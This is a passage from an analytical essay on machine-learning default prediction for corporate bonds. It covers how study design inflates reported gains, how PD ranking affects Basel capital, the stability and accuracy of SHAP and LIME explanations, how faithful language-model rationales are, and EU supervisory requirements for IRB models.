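*Learning probability of default and stress testing*, which the European Central Bank (ECB) released in August 2026, reports a much larger gain from a complex model. Nocciola and Scaglioni compared a random forest with a logistic regression on a sample of 10,000 non-financial European companies. They trained both models on data up to the end of 2019 and tested them on forecasts for the next four quarters, using companies that were not in the training data. The forest's average AUC was 0.967 and the regression's was 0.917. The 10% of cases that the forest ranked as riskiest included about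 87% of the defaults, compared with 78% for the regression.

The test design is good, but the study defines "default" unusually. A company counts as in default in any quarter when its cash and cash inflows are less than its financial expenses, which is true of about 5% of observations. Such a company might still pay its creditors on time. The definition also compares two accounting figures and applies a threshold, a kind of rule that tree-based models can easily reproduce.

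Annual accounts may make the forecasts easier still. Where a company published no quarterly figures, Nocciola and Scaglioni carried its latest accounts forward until new ones appeared. A company that was short of cash in one quarter could then count as in default in the next on the basis of the same figures. This would help explain why both models did so well one quarter ahead, with AUCs of 0.985 for the forest and 0.967 for the regression. Four quarters ahead the scores were 0.948 and 0.877, so the forest's lead grew from 0.018 to 0.071. But at some horizons the software reported that the regression's weights had not converged, and a properly fitted regression might have narrowed the gap.

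The study also suggests that the forest has a benefit in stress testing that AUC cannot measure. Nocciola and Scaglioni applied the adverse scenario from the European Union's 2023 bank stress test to the companies' accounts. The forest's average PD roughly doubled in the first year, to about 7%, while the regression's rose much less. A supervisor who wants to know how bad a recession could get may care more about this difference than about the ranking. Nobody can check the forecast, because the recession did not happen, but the same measure of default showed a jump of similar size in 2007 to 2009.

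### What inflates the gains reported for Chinese bonds

China had its first corporate bond default only in 2014. Researchers have since published many models that predict such defaults, often with high reported accuracy. *Bond defaults in China* (2025) reports an accuracy of more than 90%, significantly better than Altman's Z-score, and covers many more issuers than the international rating agencies do.

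Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the share of defaulters. For the 6,471 Chinese issuers described earlier, an accuracy of 90% would be poor, because never predicting a default would be 99.2% accurate. The same 90% would be good in a sample where half the issuers defaulted.

The Z-score is also a weak baseline. Altman fitted its weights to American manufacturers more than 50 years ago, while the new model was trained on Chinese issuers. Some of the new model's advantage must come from using relevant data, and a logistic regression fitted to the same Chinese issuers would show how much.

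Giving the complex model better inputs has a similar effect. In a second study of American bonds, Raab gave a neural network both financial ratios and text from company reports, but gave a logistic regression only the ratios. The network's AUC on held-out data was 2.4% higher, a difference that reflects both the added text and the change of model.

#### Artificial defaulters

Because defaults are rare, many researchers create artificial ones before they train a model. The usual method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), takes two similar companies that defaulted and creates an artificial one whose figures fall between theirs. If one has leverage of 80% and cash equal to 4% of its assets, and the other has 90% and 2%, the artificial company might have 85% and 3%.

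SMOTE is harmless if the researcher sets the test data aside first. If the researcher applies it before splitting the data, an invented company can land in the test set while the two real companies it was made from are in the training set. The test then overstates the model's accuracy, because the invented company is nearly a copy of those two. The test set also ends up with far too many defaulters. In the earlier example, only 12% of the model's alarms were correct, but 95% would be if half the test companies were defaulters.

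*Default Risk Identification of Chinese Corporate Bonds Using Interpretable Machine Learning* reports an average accuracy of 82.88% over four prediction windows, using bonds that defaulted between 2014 and 2024. According to its summary, the researchers applied SMOTE first and then LightGBM. If they split the data into training and test sets only after applying SMOTE, the reported accuracy is probably too high. It is also weak evidence of how much LightGBM adds unless they ran a simple model on the same test.

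#### Eight problem issuers

*Why Bonds Fail Differently?* avoided this mistake by applying SMOTE only to the training data. Its model, EMDLOT, is a neural network that combines up to 39 quarters of financial and economic figures with the risk warnings in bond prospectuses. It sorts issuers into those that pay normally, those that extend the life of their bonds, and those that default. The study removed the last two quarters of data before each default so that the model had to forecast defaults in advance.

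The sample contains 1,994 Chinese issuers from 2015 to 2024, of which 24 extended their bonds and 14 defaulted. The researchers used 80% of the issuers for training and the other 399 for testing, including five that extended and three that defaulted. In the results below, recall is the share of each class that the model identified, averaged over the three classes. Mean average precision is higher when the model ranks the issuers that belong to each class above those that don't.

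| Model | Recall | Mean average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.511 | 0.604 | 0.935 |
| XGBoost | 0.581 | 0.685 | 0.987 |
| Random forest | 0.626 | 0.737 | 0.981 |
| EMDLOT | 0.755 | 0.832 | 0.944 |

Which model performs best depends on the measure. EMDLOT has the best recall and precision, but XGBoost has a higher AUC, 0.053 above the regression's compared with 0.009 for EMDLOT. The researchers prefer recall because a missed default costs more than a false alarm, and they consider AUC misleading when so few issuers default.

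Recall here depends on very few companies. If a model classifies nearly all the healthy issuers correctly, a recall of 0.755 means it found about five of the eight problem issuers, and 0.511 means it found about two. Identifying one more of the three defaulters would raise recall by 0.11, which is more than EMDLOT's lead of 0.084 over the next-best model, a simpler neural network. The researchers averaged ten runs of each model, but if the runs used the same test issuers, repeating them adds no new defaults. They also counted only runs in which a model identified all three classes, which favors whichever model fails most often. One method had no qualifying runs, so it dropped out of the comparison.

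Much of EMDLOT's lead may come from the prospectuses. Without them, its recall fell to 0.659 and its mean average precision to 0.757, close to the random forest's results. Another possible problem is that the data for defaulters stop two quarters before default. If the data for healthy issuers continue to the end of the sample, a model could infer when each issuer's records stop from the economic figures for the last quarter, and use that to partly tell the groups apart.

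#### The same issuer on both sides of the test

Zhang and Cui (2025), in *Research on characterization and prediction of bond risk factors*, treat each bond as a separate case. They use Chinese bonds issued from 2014 to 2022 and compare several ensembles with a single decision tree, which is a weak benchmark.

An issuer often has many bonds outstanding, and if it runs out of money it is likely to default on most of them. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of all bonds to training and the rest to testing, an issuer with ten bonds has an 89% chance of having bonds in both sets. A flexible model, such as an ensemble, can then memorise the issuer's figures in training, recognise them in the test and predict the same outcome. A logistic regression with a few inputs has much less capacity to memorise, so the leak inflates both the ensemble's score and its advantage over the regression. Researchers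 can prevent this by keeping all of an issuer's bonds in the same set.

A random split causes a related problem with economic data, such as the money-supply figures Zhang and Cui include. All bonds from the same period share the same figure, so a model can learn that one value goes with the wave of defaults in 2019, when 207 Chinese bonds defaulted. It will then do well on 2019 bonds in the test set, but it may have learned nothing about how the money supply affects defaults. Only a test on later years would reveal this.

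### What better ranking does to bank capital

Fraisse and Laporte (2021), in *Return on Investment on AI*, estimated how the choice of model affects bank capital, using the corporate loans of six large banks operating in France. They used confidential reports from supervisors to build a logistic regression for each bank that resembled its actual model, then tried random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and another form of regression on the same loans.

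A bank's internal model gives each company a risk score, groups companies with similar scores into rating grades, and assigns each grade a probability of default (PD) based on the grade's long-run default rate. Fraisse and Laporte changed only the scoring step. They used the same grading procedure for every model and applied the statistical tests that ECB inspectors used between 2017 and 2019.

A better ranking can reduce a bank's required capital even if the average PD stays the same, because each increase in PD adds less capital under the Basel formula as PD rises. For example, €1 billion of loans with a PD of 2%, a loss of 45% in default and a maturity of two and a half years has risk-weighted assets of about €1,149 million. If a better model assigns a PD of 1% to 80% of the loans and 6% to the other 20%, the average is still 2%, but risk-weighted assets fall to about €1,058 million. At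 a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs about €7 million less capital.

Random forests fitted chance patterns and failed the tests. Gradient boosting led to a higher capital charge than banks would face without an internal model. Neural networks passed the tests about as well as logistic regression and in some cases reduced required capital considerably. But at one of the six banks, a single-layer network raised risk-weighted assets by 15% of the amount lent. On €10 billion of loans, that would mean €1.5 billion more in risk-weighted assets and €120 million more in required capital.

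These differences come from the inputs as well as the algorithms. The regressions used a short list of indicators, each sorted into five bands, while the other models started from all the available indicators. A saving in capital benefits only the bank unless the lower PDs turn out to be right. In a later summary, *AI and banks' own funds*, Laporte, Fraisse and Buisson (2022) still expected that machine learning could cut capital requirements substantially, but thought that opaque models and the problems of governing them might deter banks.

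### A test that would settle the size of the gain

None of these studies combines real bond defaults, a strong simple model, later test years and enough defaulters. Raab comes closest, but his regression had no transformed inputs, so it could not represent the U-shaped effects that he found in the stock-market data. A better test would work like this:

1. Collect the defaults of all issuers in a large bond market over several decades, with the accounts and prices that investors had at the time.
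2. Give the same inputs to a tree ensemble, a logistic regression with transformed inputs, and an explainable boosting machine.
3. Train each model only on outcomes known by the end of one year, and predict defaults in the next year. Then move forward a year and repeat.
4. Leave the test data as they are, with no artificial defaulters, and count each issuer once a year however many bonds it has.
5. Report the AUC, the calibration of the PDs, and the losses that an investor using each model would have avoided.

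The same issuers would appear in training and test data, but a model would learn only from their past, as an investor does when judging a company's future. Testing the model separately on issuers new to the market would show whether it has merely memorised the old ones.

Suppose the complex model's true AUC is 0.02 higher than the simpler model's, both AUCs are around 0.85, and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8. A test at the usual 5% significance level would then need about 460 defaults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Raab's American data had about 47 defaults a year after 2007, so ten years of test data would be enough.

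Defaults come in waves, which complicates even the ten-year test. In Raab's data, 141 of the roughly 600 defaults after 2007 occurred in 2009, so one recession can dominate the average. The results should therefore include separate figures for each year. An ensemble that does better only in recessions could have the same average lead as one that does slightly better every year, but it would be worth more to an investor who has to avoid large losses.

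## Whether the explanations can be trusted

Tests suggest that SHAP, a method for explaining complex models after training, usually finds most of the important inputs when there are thousands of defaults to learn from and the inputs are only weakly related. Bond data rarely meet these conditions, because few issuers default and many financial ratios measure almost the same thing. Most of the tests used consumer loans or artificial data, so SHAP's explanations are probably less accurate for bonds than the test results suggest.

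### LIME and SHAP on the same Chinese issuers

Zhang and colleagues made one of the few comparisons that use bond issuers. They released a preprint in 2025 and published a revised version, *A Framework for Interpreting Machine Learning Models in Bond Default Risk Prediction*, in the journal *Risks* in January 2026. The data cover the 6,471 Chinese issuers described earlier, 50 of which defaulted in 2019. The 16 inputs are 15 financial ratios from 2018 and the auditor's opinion, coded from 1 (the auditor could not express an opinion) to 4 (a standard clean opinion).

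Zhang and colleagues trained four models and calculated the average LIME and SHAP contribution of each input over the test issuers. They then measured how well the two lists of averages agree, using cosine similarity:

agreement = (z · w) / (‖z‖ ‖w‖)

Here z is the list of 16 SHAP averages and w is the list of 16 LIME averages. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a measure of how interpretable the model is. The last column below shows the result recalculated from their averages without the income growth input.

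| Model | AUC | Agreement | Agreement without income growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.346 | −0.49 |
| Decision tree | 0.937 | 0.171 | 0.17 |
| Random forest | 0.992 | 0.143 | 0.15 |
| XGBoost | 0.991 | −0.018 | −0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are less interpretable. The full interpretability scores fit that conclusion, but the logistic regression falls from first place to last when income growth is excluded. Its average SHAP value for income growth is 23.5, while the next largest is −3.7, so this one input almost entirely determines its score. The value must be in log-odds, where 23.5 would multiply the odds of default by about 16 billion, which is implausible for a typical company. A few companies with extreme growth rates probably produced this average, and the study does not mention trimming such values.

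The AUCs are uncertain too. With only about ten defaults in the test set, the regression's AUC has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.82. The published version lowers the decision tree's AUC to 0.888 but leaves its LIME and SHAP averages unchanged, so presumably only the AUC calculation changed, not the tree. The AUCs above 0.99 may also be inflated, because auditors usually sign the accounts for 2018 in the spring of 2019, and some of the issuers may already have defaulted by then.

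A deeper problem is that positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel when someone averages them. In a linear model with unrelated inputs, the contribution of an input is

φ = β(x − x̄)

where β is the input's weight, x the issuer's value and x̄ the average in the reference data. If leverage has a weight of 0.05, higher leverage always raises the PD. But if the test issuers have average leverage of 58% and the reference issuers 60%, the average contribution is 0.05 × (58 − 60) = −0.1. The minus sign shows only that the test issuers happen to have less debt.

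Zhang and colleagues nevertheless compare these signs with financial theory. Return on assets has the expected sign in all four models according to LIME, and short-term debt as a share of total debt does according to SHAP. The researchers suggest that both are key factors in bond defaults. They may well be right, but if a coin toss decided every sign, each method would still, on average, give one of the 16 inputs the expected sign in all four models.

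The preprint also counts the inputs to which LIME and SHAP give the same sign. It reports nine for the regression, eight for the tree, and three each for the forest and XGBoost. Its tables show eight, eight, seven and eleven respectively, which would make XGBoost the most consistent model. The published version omits the counts.

LIME and SHAP disagree sharply about the audit opinion. LIME ranks it as XGBoost's most important input, with an average contribution of −0.135, about twice the size of the next largest. SHAP's average for it is 0.0000. If no tree in the model uses the audit opinion, LIME is wrong, but if some trees do, positive and negative SHAP values have probably cancelled out in the average. Anyone with the trained model could find out by checking whether any tree splits on the audit opinion.

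Two explanation methods can agree perfectly and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. LIME and many SHAP programs, for instance, both create artificial companies without regard to how the inputs are related. A low agreement score also does not mean that a model is hard to understand, since the logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, scores only 0.346. Its weights would have shown which method described it better, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them. They acknowledge that the link between agreement and interpretability lacks a theoretical justification.

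### When two ratios measure nearly the same thing

The Chinese data include the liquidity ratio, which here means short-term assets divided by short-term debts, and the quick ratio, which leaves out inventory. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9 and a model uses only the liquidity ratio. It outputs a safety score equal to the liquidity ratio in standard units, so an average company scores 0 and an issuer two standard deviations below average on both ratios scores −2.

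How much of the −2 SHAP assigns to the quick ratio depends on how the program fills in unknown inputs. Interventional SHAP draws them from all companies. Conditional SHAP draws them from companies that resemble the issuer in the inputs already known. For a company with a quick ratio of −2, the best guess for the liquidity ratio is 0.9 × −2 = −1.8. The expected scores are therefore:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
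|---|---|---|
| Neither ratio | 0 | 0 |
| Liquidity ratio only | −2 | −2 |
| Quick ratio only | 0 | −1.8 |
| Both ratios | −2 | −2 |

In the conditional version, the quick ratio adds −1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is the average, −0.9, and the liquidity ratio gets the remaining −1.1. In the interventional version, the quick ratio adds nothing in either order, so the liquidity ratio gets the whole −2.

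Both are correct answers to different questions. Interventional SHAP shows which inputs the model uses, which is what a validator looking for faults needs. Conditional SHAP shows how much each input reveals about the score, which is more useful to an investor asking what kind of company gets a bad score. A validator who read conditional SHAP as interventional would wrongly conclude that the model uses the quick ratio. Neither version shows what the company should do, since borrowing for ten years and keeping the cash, for example, would raise both ratios together.

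When a model uses both the quick ratio and the liquidity ratio, interventional SHAP can also rely on forecasts for companies that could not exist, namely ones whose quick ratio exceeds their liquidity ratio. Partial dependence plots have the same weakness.

When ratios are correlated, models can also reach the same forecast in different ways. A model that uses only the quick ratio would score this issuer −2 as well, and so would a model that averages the two ratios. Interventional SHAP would attribute −2 to the quick ratio in the first model and −1 in the second. When a bank retrains an ensemble, which ratio the trees use may depend on chance, so the explanation can change even if the forecast does not.

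One remedy is to treat related inputs as a group, as with the two cash ratios in the Italian forest. A combined entry called "liquidity" would get −2 in every case above. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of explanations of machine learning models for credit decisions*, a working paper from Spain's central bank, point out that grouping also reduces computation, whereas versions of SHAP that handle related inputs directly require a lot of computation. But grouping loses detail. A company with a normal liquidity ratio and a very low quick ratio may have a warehouse full of goods it can't sell, and the combined entry would hide that.

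The choice of SHAP version may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In *On Machine Learning models explainability in the banking sector*, García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) compared interventional and path-dependent SHAP, the two versions in the standard SHAP software, on a real credit database. The results were very similar even though inputs were correlated. But path-dependent SHAP, which fills in unknown inputs by following the trees' own splits, is only a rough substitute for conditional SHAP. Like interventional SHAP, it gives zero to any input that no tree uses, so we can learn little from the comparison about the gap between 0 and −0.9.

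### The same issuer in a different portfolio

García-Céspedes and colleagues consider it a more serious problem that an issuer's explanation depends on the other companies in the data. In a linear model, this happens because each contribution is measured from the portfolio average. Suppose an issuer has leverage of 60% and the model gives leverage a weight of 0.05 per percentage point. Leverage contributes +0.5 to the issuer's log-odds if the portfolio average is 50%, but −0.5 if the average is 70%. The issuer, the model and the PD are the same in both cases, but one report lists leverage as a reason for concern and the other lists it as a strength.

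García-Céspedes and colleagues found that explanations can change considerably when the reference data change. They warn that a client's explanation may change over time even if the client does not, and that two banks using the same commercial model may give the same client different reasons. This happens because SHAP compares the issuer with an average that has changed, not because SHAP has made an error. An investor can avoid most of the confusion by fixing one set of reference companies and naming it in every report.

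The effect is likely to be largest at the start of a crisis. As other companies' earnings collapse, an issuer whose interest coverage has not changed will start to look strong by comparison, and its coverage may switch from a reason for a high probability of default to a reason for a low one.

A crisis can also change which inputs matter most overall, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The companies may have become more different from one another, or the retrained model may have learned a new relationship. A validator can separate the two by running both the old and the new model on both sets of companies. Here are invented figures for the importance of interest coverage, measured as its average absolute contribution in log-odds:

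| | Companies before the crisis | Companies during the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before the crisis | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model trained during the crisis | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The importance of coverage rose from 0.20 to 0.50, mostly because the companies changed. Changing only the companies doubles the old model's figure to 0.40, and switching to the new model on the same data raises it another 25%. The growing importance of cash in the Italian forest during 2012 and 2013 probably reflects both effects, because the researchers retrained the model each year.

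### Retraining and scarce defaulters

Chance in the training process can also change an explanation. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 inputs by SHAP importance in each model.

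The credit limit ranked as the most important input in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four, and the least important input came last every time. In the middle, one input (whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005) held 25 different ranks between 15th and 61st. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, was still 0.98, so a high overall score can hide large changes in a single input's rank.

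Lin and Wang advise lenders to give an input with an unstable rank extra scrutiny before citing it as a reason for a decision. For a bond investor, the first few reasons for a high probability of default therefore deserve more trust than the twentieth. Even those first few may be less stable for bonds than in the Taiwanese data if the bond data contain fewer than its 6,636 defaulters.

Explanations seem to be less stable when defaulters are scarce. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, were the first to study this. They made defaulters progressively rarer in data on British residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020, and found that both LIME and SHAP became less stable. Results were similar on two public credit-scoring datasets.

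Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this to models that take the size of each loan into account. Such a model treats a missed default on a large loan as a worse error than one on a small loan, which would also suit an investor whose holdings differ in size. They used four public datasets with between 1,000 and 112,915 loans, none of them bonds, and proceeded as follows:

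1. They resampled the training data so that defaulters made up a chosen share, between 1% and 30%, while the total number of loans stayed the same.
2. They drew 25 such samples for each share and trained every model on each sample.
3. They calculated the SHAP and LIME importance of each input on the test data.
4. They measured how much the importance figures and their order varied across the 25 samples.

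One measure of how stable an explanation is across samples is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If leverage has an importance of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 in three samples, the coefficient is about 7%. If the figures are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, it is 67%, although the average is the same.

The models that took loan size into account saved money but had significantly less stable explanations than ordinary models, especially when defaulters were rare. Ballegeer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between cost and interpretability. Similarly, *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) concludes that good predictions alone do not make a model reliable.

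Ballegeer and colleagues kept the number of loans constant, so a sample with 1% defaulters has a thirtieth as many defaulters as one with 30%. The instability may therefore come from the small number of defaulters as much as from their small share. Collecting defaults from more years adds information about why companies default, while deleting survivors only raises the share of defaulters. The Chinese issuers have a lower default rate (0.77%) and fewer defaulters (about 40 in the training data) than most of these samples.

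### Checking explanations against known answers

A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need data in which they already know which inputs matter. Alonso and Carbó created 250 artificial datasets for this purpose, each with 50,000 to 150,000 loan applicants and a default rate of 3% to 7%. The figures here come from their 2022 working paper. *Computational Economics* published a version of the study in November 2025.

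They controlled the importance of each input mainly through overlap. An input is useless if defaulters and survivors have the same range of values for it, and very informative if their values hardly overlap. They then weakened the inputs by adding random noise, deleting some values and shuffling others. They scored each input by adding up all four handicaps, including overlap, so the inputs with the lowest scores were the most important.

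Alonso and Carbó trained XGBoost and a neural network on each dataset and compared the true ranking of the inputs with the rankings from SHAP and permutation importance. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The version used here gives 78% of the weight to the top ten inputs. The figures below are averages over the 250 datasets, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

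| Model | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.663 (0.337 to 0.867) | 0.564 (0.297 to 0.782) |
| Neural network | 0.558 (0.322 to 0.727) | 0.555 (0.312 to 0.724) |

SHAP did clearly better than permutation importance for XGBoost, but the two methods did not differ significantly for the neural network. A random order of 76 inputs would score about 0.17, so SHAP recovers much of the true order on average, but its worst result is much closer to random than to perfect. In one dataset with 76 inputs, SHAP correctly ranked the most important input first but put the second and third most important 10th and 15th, so an analyst who read only the top five reasons would have missed both.

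These inputs were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. In *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, Alonso Robisco and Carbo also describe a dataset of 40 inputs in which the ten most important had correlations of 0.4. SHAP again found the most important input, but it ranked the second and third most important 3rd and 8th. One dataset can't show how much correlation matters, and 0.4 is far below the correlation an analyst would expect between two versions of the same ratio.

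The test also doesn't separate SHAP's errors from the model's. SHAP describes the model, but Alonso and Carbó compare its explanations with the truth about the data. If XGBoost learned to rely on the wrong input and SHAP reported this correctly, SHAP would still get a lower score. This may partly explain why the scores were lower for the neural network, which also predicted defaults less well (an average AUC of 0.831, against 0.881 for XGBoost). A researcher could test SHAP alone by writing the model's formula by hand, as in the example with the two liquidity ratios.

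Even the smallest of these datasets has about 1,500 defaulters. The results are encouraging for a large consumer lender, but nobody has shown that SHAP would do as well with 50 defaulters and 16 overlapping ratios.

### Explanations that look right but mislead

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several general limits of post hoc explanations. An explanation may not reflect what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different one. No accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete. An explanation can be plausible but misleading, and people can manipulate a model so that its explanations hide what it relies on.

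A bank can also mislead a supervisor without tampering with its model or miscalculating an explanation. It can try SHAP and LIME, several sets of reference companies and a dozen random seeds, then show the supervisor the explanation that makes the model look most sensible. The supervisor can guard against this by asking the bank to choose the method and settings before it sees the results, or by having someone else run the calculation.

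Honest analysts can mislead themselves in a similar way. They may not check an explanation based on leverage and interest coverage, because it looks right to anyone who knows finance. They look more closely at an explanation based on an odd input, although it might be the accurate one, as it was with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example.

### Written reasons from language models

A large language model can estimate an issuer's probability of default from its accounts and news coverage, and write a paragraph of reasons for the estimate. The paragraph is easier to read than a list of SHAP values, but it does not necessarily describe how the model reached the estimate.

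A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using calculations with billions of parameters. It writes its reasons for a probability of default (PD) the same way, so they are not a record of those calculations. If the model gives the PD first, it then writes reasons that fit that number. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the PD, but so can factors the text doesn't mention.

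Suppose an analyst tests a language model on the 2020 accounts of a well-known property developer that defaulted in 2021. The model gives a PD of 40% and lists high leverage and falling sales as its reasons. Articles about the default in its training data may also have influenced the estimate. If they did, the stated reasons are sensible but incomplete, and the result is not evidence of how well the model would predict default for a company whose future is still unknown. Removing the company's name might not help, because the figures may be enough to identify it.

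An analyst can test the model's stated reasons by changing the facts. If the model attributes a high PD to leverage of 80%, the analyst can change leverage to 40% and run the model again. If the PD stays the same, leverage was probably not the reason. The analyst also has to change the interest bill and any other figures that reveal the debt, or the model may infer it from them. Each version needs several runs because a language model's output can vary even when the input stays the same, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. If the PD ranges from 30% to 50% over 20 runs on identical accounts, a fall from 40% to 35% after one change may be only random variation.

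Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's observation that there are no established methods for explaining the output of language models. This makes it difficult to explain a language model's output the way SHAP explains a tree ensemble's.

A more modest use of a language model is to explain another model's forecast. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) is about this use. A tree ensemble might calculate the PD and SHAP might calculate each variable's contribution to it, while the language model only puts the numbers into sentences. Software can check that the text repeats the numbers correctly, but it is harder to catch a reason that the language model has added. For example, the language model could turn "Leverage adds 5.5 percentage points to the PD" into "the PD is high because the company borrowed too much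 for an acquisition", although the forecasting model had no data on acquisitions. Any error in the SHAP values would also carry over into the text.

### What defenders answer and what they would check

Defenders of post hoc explanation can accept most of these findings and still think the method useful. In Lin and Wang's study, the most important inputs were stable, and those are the ones people act on. Alonso Robisco and Carbo describe the accuracy of SHAP and permutation importance as reasonably high given the difficulty of their test. The study of large North American companies showed that correlated inputs also cause problems for readable models.

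These replies are good where defaults are plentiful but weaker for bonds, where defaults are rare. For bonds, an interpretable model at least shows exactly how much weight it gives each of the overlapping ratios.

Others argue that explanations should be tested as part of normal model validation. In *Integrating traditional and non-traditional model risk frameworks in credit scoring*, du Toit, Schutte and Raubenheimer propose adding tests based on Shapley values to the checks that banks already run on credit models, so that validators can see how a machine-learning model uses its inputs. Their framework is for credit scoring in general, and a bond investor would have to adapt it to data with far fewer defaults.

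The most informative check would be to repeat Alonso and Carbó's experiment with the investor's own data:

1. Keep the real ratios of the real issuers, so that the correlations are realistic.
2. Replace the real defaults with invented ones that follow a known rule, for example that only leverage and cash matter.
3. Create about as many defaults as the real data contain.
4. Train the ensemble, calculate the SHAP values and see whether leverage and cash come out on top.
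5. Repeat this a few hundred times with different random draws and different rules.

If SHAP finds the right inputs in 95% of the trials with invented default rules, the investor has a reason to trust it on real defaults, but if it finds them in only half, its explanations of a real issuer's PD are not much use, however plausible they sound. The test requires only computer time. Its weakness is that real defaults may follow a more complicated rule than any the investor invents.

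For everyday reports, an investor could retrain the ensemble 100 times on random samples of the same issuers and show how much each contribution varies. The report for one issuer might look like this:

| Reason | Average contribution to the PD | Range in 95 of 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | +2.1 points | +1.6 to +2.7 |
| Liquidity (both ratios together) | +1.2 points | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| Inventory turnover | +0.4 points | −0.6 to +1.3 |

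A portfolio manager could reasonably ask the issuer about its debts and cash, but should ignore inventory turnover, because it raises the predicted probability of default in some models and lowers it in others.

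## What supervisors require of models that set bank capital

A bank that uses a default model to set its capital has to defend the model to its supervisor, because a PD that is too low leaves the bank with too little capital to absorb losses. A portfolio manager using the same model can ignore a reason that changes each time the model is retrained. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, supervisors let approved banks use their own PDs to calculate the capital they need for loans and for bonds held outside their trading business. Several of the conditions for approval in effect require banks to explain their models.

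### How a PD becomes a capital requirement

The formula for companies estimates how much a bank would lose in a very bad year, beyond what it already expects to lose:

capital = exposure × LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

LGD (loss given default) is the share of its money that the bank loses in a default. N is the area under the normal curve, R reflects how strongly companies tend to default together, and m adds capital for longer maturities. Suppose a bank holds €100 million of one issuer's bonds with a PD of 2%, an LGD of 40% and a maturity of two and a half years:

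1. R is 0.16 at this PD, and the formula turns 2% into a default rate of 19%. Only one year in a thousand should be worse.
2. Subtracting the 2% that the bank expects anyway leaves 17%.
3. Multiplying by the LGD of 40% gives a loss of 6.8%.
4. The maturity factor is 1.2, which raises the requirement to 8.2%, or €8.2 million.

With a PD of 1%, the same bonds would require €6.6 million. Halving the PD therefore cuts the capital the bank must hold against them by a fifth, whether or not the lower estimate is accurate.

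The PD matters even more for large issuers. For companies with annual sales above €500 million, current EU rules let banks estimate only the PD and fix the LGD, at 40% for ordinary unsecured debt of non-financial companies. The rules also set a minimum PD of 0.05%, so an estimate below that does not reduce required capital any further.

According to the ECB (2025), the banks it supervises directly had €7.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets in June 2024. Credit risk made up about 83% of this, and banks used internal models for about 60% of the credit-risk part. Roughly €3.7 trillion of risk-weighted assets therefore depended on banks' own estimates.

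### Rules that came before machine learning

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international minimum standards, warned about a "black box" in 2001, when the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach was still a proposal. Its present rules require a bank to satisfy its supervisor that a model predicts well and does not distort its capital requirements. A bank that buys a model can't justify missing documentation by citing the vendor's trade secrets.

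EU law contains similar demands. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks across the EU, examined how they would apply to machine learning in a discussion paper. Five of the requirements that the EBA (2021) discussed bear directly on explanation:

- The inputs must be a reasonable basis for the forecast, and the resulting estimates must be "plausible and intuitive".
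- The bank must document the model's theory, assumptions and weaknesses. An outsider should be able to understand why a company is in a particular rating grade and reproduce the result.
- Directors and senior managers must approve the material parts of the rating process and understand in general how it works.
- People must add their own judgement when they build the model and when they know something relevant that it leaves out.
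- The bank must use the ratings in its actual lending and risk management. This "use test" is there to stop banks from keeping a model only because it lowers their capital.

No rule on this list forbids a particular algorithm. A logistic regression with eight sensible inputs meets most of the rules with little extra work, because a validator can check in a few minutes whether the sign of each weight makes sense. A boosted ensemble has no such weights, so the bank has to find another way to show that the model meets the rules.

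### Where the European Banking Authority saw difficulties

The EBA observed that IRB models had hardly changed in 15 to 20 years. It cited surveys by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, showing that banks had moved machine learning away from regulatory uses and towards tasks such as credit monitoring between 2018 and 2019. Banks expected supervisors to reject models whose logic was hard to justify.

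The two steps of building an IRB model present different difficulties. The first step sorts companies into grades, and the EBA thought that banks might struggle to show a clear economic link between the inputs and the ranking. The second step gives each grade a PD. The rules require at least five years of history for this, which may not exist for new kinds of data such as social media posts. Company accounts and share prices go back decades, so a bond-issuer model that uses them meets the requirement.

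Validation is harder too. When an ensemble's performance drops, the bank must find out why, which takes longer if nobody can trace how an input affects the score. Validators also have to challenge the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. The EBA gave the depth of a decision tree as an example. Depth alone can make a tree unreadable. A tree with two levels of questions can give at most four different forecasts and use at most three inputs, while one with ten levels can give up to 1,024 forecasts and use up to 1,023 inputs.

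The EBA also admitted that the use test could discourage banks from adopting better lending models. A bank's capital model must also play an essential role in lending, so the bank has less reason to introduce an ensemble that would improve its lending decisions if it can't get that ensemble approved for capital.

### What the banks answered

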